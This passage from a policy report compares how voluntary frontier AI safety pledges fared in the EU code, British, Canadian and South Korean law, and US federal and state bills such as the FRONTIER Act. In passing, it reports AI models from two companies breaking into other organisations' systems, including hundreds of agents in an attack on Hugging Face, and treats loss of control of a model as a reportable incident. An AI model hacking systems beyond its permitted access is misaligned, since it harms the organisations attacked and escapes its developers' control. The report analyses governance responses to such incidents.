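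### Promises as evidence of compliance

The ratchet hypothesis holds only if the pledges help bring about the law, and in Europe they mostly didn't. Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models before the White House commitments existed. Three governments did propose relying on promises instead, as a way to avoid the duties.

The influence of voluntary commitments is much easier to see in the code than in the law. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on rules in several places at once. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 in California and then helped to draft the code. Companies had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, and the drafters made these a way to show compliance with a law that already applied.

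This makes the outcomes harder to classify. The promises to test models and to protect their weights have become law, because Article 55 requires both. The promises to write a safety framework and to stop if the risks are too high appear only in the code, so strictly speaking they have stalled, as most of the promises on disinformation did. But the Commission will judge signatories' compliance with the Act mainly by whether they keep these promises, so the change for those companies is greater than "stalled" suggests.

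Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but it had also signed the code, which has no stated exception for a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic could try to write one into its own definition of acceptable risk, but would have to defend that definition to the AI Office. It could also leave the code, but would then have to show another adequate way of reducing systemic risk.

The code can become stricter over time, though not automatically. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Companies can then choose whether to sign the new version.

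## Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain, Canada and South Korea each sponsored voluntary AI safety commitments and also planned a law. By December 2026, only South Korea had a law in force. Canada's bill had lapsed in Parliament, and British ministers had never published theirs.

### Britain: the bill that never appeared

Britain put a lot of money and prestige into voluntary cooperation. It hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023 and co-hosted the second, in Seoul. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release if their developers agree. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

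The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". An opinion piece, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), mentions talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024. Neither the draft nor a promised consultation had appeared by spring 2026.

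British ministers originally planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Leading developers already did this voluntarily, so the bill would have made an existing practice mandatory, as the ratchet hypothesis predicts. By June 2025 the government had postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment in AI.

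Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session that would also cover copyright. This probably made a law harder to pass, because rules for a few AI developers now had to wait for a settlement between the AI industry and musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney.

The government did plan to legislate on other AI matters. In June 2026, Liz Kendall promised an "AI Growth Lab" in a Regulating for Growth Bill, as part of an effort to remove regulatory barriers to AI adoption (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament in February that regulators should control the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that approach, a bank's regulator polices how the bank uses a model, and the model's developer has few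 duties.

### A threat with no trigger

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and kept Narayan as AI minister. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Narayan said that Britain could legislate if its voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* calls this one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to act. But Narayan did not say how the government would decide whether the arrangements had failed, whereas the European Commission had given the car makers a numerical target and a deadline.

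The arrangements ran into a serious problem within weeks. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and opposition MPs raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* explains that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. By 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

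A British law might not have prevented the gap. A company ordered by Washington to withhold a model and by London to hand it over would have had to disobey one government or keep the model out of Britain. Still, the episode showed that Britain could lose its voluntary access because of another government's decision, even if the companies were willing to cooperate.

Parliament was meanwhile pressing for a law. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. On 8 September, Figueiredo reported that ministers would not support a ban on superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures on national security (*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

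The proposed ban was a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators can't test an AI system before its release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. It wanted a single AI regulator with both powers. It also wanted to require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). That requirement was the core of the bill that ministers had shelved in 2025.

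The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was less convinced that new legislation was needed, and told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This is a fair objection to part of the committee's case, but data protection law was never meant to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control. The government's reply was due by 14 November. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

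The nearest thing to a binding rule is a set of planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords by October. Narayan said that month that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and was looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no timetable and no obligation on developers. She warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. A hospital hacked by an AI agent might then have to report the attack, while the agent's developer would not. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

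On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee credited voluntary cooperation with enabling AISI's work, but said it didn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

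Burnham answered MPs' questions on AI twelve days later. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister had picked up many of the committee's principles. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Britain could therefore sponsor another international agreement before turning the last set of promises into law.

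The promises have stalled in Britain, and the voluntary arrangements may be part of the reason. Narayan said in August that he would regulate if they stopped working, which implied that he didn't need to while they worked. This is close to what economists call preemption. However, Mediafax attributes the 2025 delay to American policy and investment, not to satisfaction with what companies had promised. The public wasn't satisfied, and in a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of people in Britain wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

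### Canada: a temporary code that outlived its bill

Canada's industry minister announced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus were among the first to sign, but the leading American developers were not. Signatories promised to assess and reduce risks, test their systems and help people recognise AI-generated content. Developers of systems for public use also promised third-party audits before release, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments included.

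The government presented the code as a stopgap until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) took effect. Ministers had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law. The code can't have prompted the bill, which was introduced more than a year earlier.

The code might still have influenced the bill's content. AIDA originally imposed duties on "high-impact" systems and left the definition to later regulations. In November 2023, two months after announcing the code, the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose AI. But ChatGPT had come out between the original bill and the code, and it gave the government a reason both to introduce the code and to amend the bill.

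AIDA never got out of committee. Critics said that the government had consulted too little and left too much to regulations, and the privacy provisions gave legislators a second large subject to debate. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and he had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. Mark Carney's government won the April election and didn't bring AIDA back. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

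AIDA died two weeks before Trump returned to office, so pressure from his administration can't explain its death, though it could help explain why nobody revived the bill.

The code is still in place without the law it was supposed to lead to, and it carries no penalties. Meanwhile, Carney signed an international call for control of frontier AI models in September 2026, and Canada renewed an AI security partnership with Britain the following month. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) lists the partnership's priorities as security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. These could help Canadian officials write a future law, but they don't bind any developer. By this report's scoring, the code's promises, including outside audits, have stalled.

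### South Korea: a law with small penalties

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry by supporting research, training data and data centres. It also sets duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, rules on telling people when they are dealing with generative AI, and a safety duty for very large models.

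The safety duty applies to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of serious, widespread harm to life, safety or basic rights. The government set these criteria by decree, and the compute threshold is the same as in the American state laws. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

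Very few models had passed this threshold by May 2026, and probably none of them was Korean. Naver and Samsung, the two Korean companies that signed the Seoul commitments, may therefore have no duty under this part of the Act. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market, and the largest of these must appoint a representative in Korea.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion earns that in roughly two minutes. The ministry can fine a company for failing to manage risks only if the company disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so a company could ignore the safety duty throughout 2026 at little legal risk.

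The text of the Act doesn't mention the Seoul commitments. Its duty to identify, assess and reduce risks resembles the first of them, but many documents on risk management use similar language. The Act's history is better evidence of whether the commitments influenced it. South Korea was already working on an AI law when it hosted the summit. Legislators introduced the first AI bills in 2020, and a combined version cleared a subcommittee in February 2023, five months before the White House commitments. The duty based on training computation appears to have come later, so the Seoul commitments could have influenced that part, but so could the EU's AI Act, which already used a computation threshold.

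Under this report's scoring, the promise to assess and manage severe risks held in South Korea, though only for the few models above the threshold. The promises to publish a safety framework and to halt a dangerous model stalled. The Act makes companies report to the ministry, not to the public, and doesn't set a level of risk at which they must stop.

### Why the results differed

The status of each bill when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 is a good place to start.

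| | Britain | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bill | None published | June 2022 | 2020 |
| Main voluntary commitments | Seoul, May 2024 | National code, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| Status on 20 January 2025 | Planned | Dead for two weeks | Passed; promulgated the next day |
| Status in December 2026 | Amendments on AI incidents planned for a cyber bill | No replacement law | In force; fines suspended |

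South Korea had already passed its law when American policy changed. Repealing it would have required another vote in the National Assembly, whereas Britain could abandon its plan by doing nothing. South Korea's law was also so mild that American companies had little reason to oppose it.

A shortage of parliamentary time does not fully explain why South Korea passed a law and Britain and Canada did not. South Korea's earlier bills also lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, days after the Seoul summit, but legislators introduced new ones and passed a law within seven months. Canada's new government chose not to try again. Britain had time for a Regulating for Growth Bill and for 64 government amendments to its cyber bill, so its lack of a frontier AI bill looks more like a choice.

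Political upheaval does not always stop a law. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared martial law that month. The Korean bill may have survived because both main parties supported it, while AIDA depended on a collapsing minority government. The Korean Act's support for industry probably also helped, because it gave legislators a reason to vote for the Act even if they cared little about AI safety. AIDA and Britain's narrow testing bill offered companies far less.

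Canada was working on a law before the pledges but has none in force, so an early start clearly wasn't enough. It may still have helped, because South Korea, the only one of the three countries with a law in force, started earliest.

Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. South Korea had favorable timing, cross-party support, mild duties and an early start, and any of these could explain why it passed a law when Britain and Canada did not. The comparison is even weaker evidence of what the pledges did, because all three governments sponsored them. To measure their effect, researchers would need similar countries that never asked companies for pledges.

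## Washington: pledges, reversals and the fight over state laws

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that turned part of that year's voluntary pledges into a legal duty, before any legislature had done so. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, making the US federal government also the first to withdraw such a duty. His administration has since preferred voluntary agreements and has tried to stop the states from making their own binding rules.

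### A duty that lasted less than fifteen months

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 a little over three months after the first seven companies made their White House commitments. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. California later chose the same threshold.

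The order made one pledge compulsory, the promise to share safety information with the government. It didn't specify which tests to run, and a company with alarming results could still release its model.

Trump revoked the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, the online policy archive, now lists it as defunct. The companies' voluntary pledges stayed in place after the duty based on them ended. This is a clear reversal, but it is better evidence about executive orders than about pledges, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature.

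In early June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Biden's reports were compulsory, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) goes too far in calling this a full circle. Companies may still feel some pressure to take part, since the same administration kept new American models away from British testers for a time. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained in August about "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and about unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security.

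### Attempts to override the states

A president can't preempt state laws alone, so Republicans first tried to do it through Congress. In 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to StateScoop. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

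That November, House leaders considered adding a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, and Trump urged them to do it (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). That attempt failed too. By March 2026 they hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

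Meanwhile, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from funds in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that were not needed for building networks. In the order, Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its law against deception overrides state AI laws, and the commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026. In March, the White House (2026) had also sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

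| Date | Measure | Legal force against state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | None; the Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies, which can sue states or withhold grants; doesn't cancel any state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | None; a proposal to Congress |
| July 2026 | FTC's proposed policy statement | None by itself; it gives the agency's view, and courts can disagree |
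| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | None yet; would override some state laws if Congress passed it |

A state could still lose money or face an expensive lawsuit under the December order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

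The White House may have had more effect with a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, though the letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before the letter, and it died in the state Senate afterwards. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by more than two to one. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent his win, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

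### The accord of September 2026

By September, the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put the administration under pressure to act on AI safety itself. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks:

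1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

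The clause on hacking appears to be a direct response to the summer's incidents. In 2023 the companies promised to test for cyber risks, but none of their pledges was as specific about a model breaking into systems on its own. The outside auditor is also new. The companies had promised in 2023 to have outside experts help attack their models, but not to let an auditor check whether their controls worked.

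The accord is weaker in other respects. None of its four layers has a deadline or requires a company to publish anything, whereas the 2023 signatories promised public reports on significant models. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. It also has nothing like the Seoul promise to halt. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first signatories in 2023 but didn't sign this time, while xAI signed its first White House pledge.

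The verbs also affect what the companies promised. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports the safeguards as things that companies "should" do, while Kumari reports that they "will" meet regularly to set standards, which is a promise. The accord's last sentence describes each company as "committed to doing this", so a company that never hired an auditor would find it hard to claim that it had broken no promise, even though "should" alone only describes good conduct.

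The biggest change from 2023 is what the companies expected to come next. The first pledges were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The accord says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, takes Sacks to mean that the job was done. If the administration shares that view, the accord is preemption in the economists' sense, voluntary action that forestalls regulation.

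### The Senate in the same weeks

The timing in the Senate doesn't show that the accord stopped a law. Early in September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. On the morning of the 29th, before the companies signed, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks had stalled. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, but the bill also faced older obstacles. Many Republicans were reluctant to regulate the industry at all. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, thought the bill relied too heavily on reporting incidents after they happened (*'I'm not a doomer'*, The Straits Times).

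Two other bills failed because a Republican objected, so their failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in every advanced model. Unanimous consent lets the Senate act without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it. Rand Paul, also a Republican, did so because he thought the requirement might reach ordinary medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two days after the accord, Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reported that a Republican objection had also blocked a safety bill of Warner's.

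### When a broken promise counts as deception

With no federal statute on frontier models, the main federal remedy for a broken safety promise is the FTC's power to act against deceptive business practices. To win a case, the commission has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead people, that people acting reasonably would take it that way, and that it mattered to their choices.

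Suppose a company that signed the accord says on its website that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but it has never hired one. A reasonable reader would believe the false statement, but the commission would still have to show that it mattered to customers. Someone asking a chatbot for recipes may not care about audits, but a bank choosing a model to handle its accounts probably would.

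A broken promise about the future is harder to punish than a false statement about the present. If the company had said in September 2026 that it *would* hire an auditor and then changed its mind, the FTC would have to argue that it never meant to hire one or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it. The FTC's case would be much weaker against a company that openly announced the change. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would be difficult to challenge because the company published and explained its new policy.

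The penalties are also limited. For a first offence, the commission usually can't fine a company. It can order the company to stop misleading people, and fine it if it breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission couldn't go straight to federal court for it. Members of the public can't sue under the FTC Act. The FTC therefore gives companies a reason to describe their safety work accurately, but little reason to do more of it.

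### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal for what it called "reverse federalism", a federal law that adopts recent and pending state laws (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Analysts at DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for frontier AI drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

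Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. On 23 July they introduced the frontier rules as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. California's act uses almost the same words, which is good evidence that lawmakers can write a company practice into a state statute and then into a federal bill.

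The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The full framework duties apply to developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. This would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is too low for California's test. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, have further duties.

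Incidents include any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's act didn't cover.

#### Two kinds of outside check

As in Illinois, every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. The auditor would see unredacted documents, and the company would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days.

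Very large developers would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards are *adequate* and report at least every six months. This addresses the main weakness of a compliance audit, which a company can pass by promising very little. But the bill itself wouldn't oblige a company to adopt the organisation's recommended fixes. The company would have to explain what it will do about them, and officials could write rules on when correction becomes compulsory.

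The test of adequacy could also be generous. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $400 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. An assessor might reasonably refuse to treat human lives this way, but the definition doesn't rule out doing so.

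The bill is stricter than California's act towards the invented Californian developer that promised four weeks of outside testing and allowed one. A court could fine the company up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, or up to $30 million over 30 days, which settles a question that California's act leaves open. If the company rewrote its framework before the release, the new version would still have to meet federal minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The licensed organisation could also say that one week of testing was too little.

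#### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would run on a short timetable:

- The secretary issues a provisional order. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem or argue its case first, unless the danger is too urgent.
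- The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to justify the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the company waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the decision comes on day 40, the secretary has five days to issue a final order.
- A final order lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

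A company couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so it might in theory be able to afford to defy an order. The bill deals with this by making wilful violations a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

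Of the current American proposals described here, this bill comes closest to making the Seoul promise to halt enforceable. But the companies promised to stop on their own when a model crossed their thresholds, whereas under the bill they could continue until the commerce secretary intervened, which the secretary "may" do but doesn't have to. Because the president can fire the secretary, an administration eager for faster AI development could leave the power unused. Section 8 would also bar the president from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way, which would protect companies from improvised orders but leave the government fewer options if the secretary hesitated.

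#### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it was aimed at. States could still protect minors, apply general laws such as those on consumer protection, and regulate how businesses use AI.

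A state might argue that a law already in force isn't "new", although the summary makes the sponsors' intention fairly clear. The three areas don't include whistleblower protection or a ban on releasing dangerous models. California could therefore probably keep its whistleblower rules, and a state might even be free to revive the ban that Newsom vetoed and Hochul negotiated away. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

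### One national standard?

Supporters of preemption say companies can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of state laws could cause the United States to fall behind China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

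These figures are weak support for preempting frontier safety laws in particular. About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and the large companies that must follow them in full can afford to handle the few differences between the states' rules.

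A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can see classified intelligence, license auditors for the whole country and, under Section 8, suspend a model everywhere in the United States at once. California can't do most of this. That is a reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't mean states must stop regulating AI.

Opponents of preemption point out that states acted while Congress didn't. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" and said that restricting them would be a generational mistake. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed preemption. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

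The revocation of Executive Order 14110 gives supporters of state laws another argument. If only federal law applied, no state could make up for weak federal enforcement with its own law. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but only the federal government could tighten the rules.

### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she released an outline that replaces Section 9 with floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in force. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked for a federal "regulatory floor" a year earlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI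 systems that help build their successors.

By the end of November, Trahan hadn't released the full text, which left open important details, including whether a court would compare state and federal law as a whole or rule by rule. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, but a future California law might combine a slower deadline with stricter audits. A floor also gives companies less of what they wanted from preemption, because each state could still add requirements.

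Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and someone will then have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan's version could pass the new House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree there. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Obernolte's support would therefore still be valuable,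 and he may want stronger preemption in return.

The parties may find it easier to agree on the duties than on preemption. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The companies had already accepted outside auditors in Illinois law, and by the end of that month they had also done so in the White House accord.

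Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. If some of them copy Illinois's law before Congress acts, companies will have more reason to accept a federal law, but more senators will have a state law to defend.

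## Which promises became legal duties, and whether the pledges were the cause

A law can turn a company's promise into two quite different duties. It can require the company to do what it promised, or it can require only that the company tell people what it does. The table below separates the two for the eight White House commitments and six main promises from Seoul. The entries mean:

- *Act*: the law requires the company to do the promised thing, or most of it.
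- *Disclose*: the law requires the company to publish or report something on the subject, but sets no standard for what it does. If the promise was itself to publish or share something, this is all that the company promised.
- *Absent*: the law requires neither.
- *(code)*: the duty appears only in the EU's code of practice, so it binds only signatories.

| Promise | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Act and code |
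|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: red-team models | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Act |
| White House: share information on risks | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| White House: guard model weights | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Act |
| White House: reward outsiders who find flaws | Absent | Absent | Absent | Act (code) |
| White House: watermark sound and pictures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Act |
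| White House: report on new models | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| White House: research societal risks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| White House: help with society's great challenges | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul: assess and reduce severe risks | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Act |
| Seoul: set risk thresholds | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Act (code) |
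| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose (code) |
| Seoul: follow that framework | Act | Act | Act | Act (code) |
| Seoul: halt if risks stay too high | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Act (code) |
| Seoul: explain what part outsiders play | Disclose | Disclose | Act | Act (code) |

The California column is based on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois column is based on the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's summary of the final bill lists the same main duties.

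California law requires roughly what companies promised in five of the 14 promises: to share information with the government, report on new models, publish a framework, follow it, and explain what part outsiders play. In another five, companies promised to do something, but the law requires them only to describe how they do it. The law leaves out the other four. New York's column is identical and Illinois's differs in one cell, so the three columns are closer to one result than to three.

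Even the five good matches are partial. The companies agreed in the White House commitments that reports on new models should discuss their effects on fairness and bias, but the only risks SB 53 requires large developers to summarise are catastrophic ones. The companies also promised to share information with each other, while the American laws require reports only to the state and the public.

The EU column lists nine duties to act, but only four of them are in the AI Act itself. The entry on rewarding outsiders only loosely matches the pledge, because the code requires signatories to give researchers access and protection from retaliation but doesn't require them to offer prizes.

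### The promise to halt

Four texts since 2024 would give legal force to something like the Seoul promise to halt. They differ mainly in who judges the danger.

| Text | Who judges whether a model is too dangerous | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, by its own thresholds | Voluntary; several signatories have weakened it |
| SB 1047, 2024 | The company, then a court if the state sues | Newsom vetoed it |
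| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | The company, then a court if the state sues | Hochul signed it, then replaced it |
| EU code, July 2025 | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8, July 2026 | The commerce secretary | Congress has not passed it |

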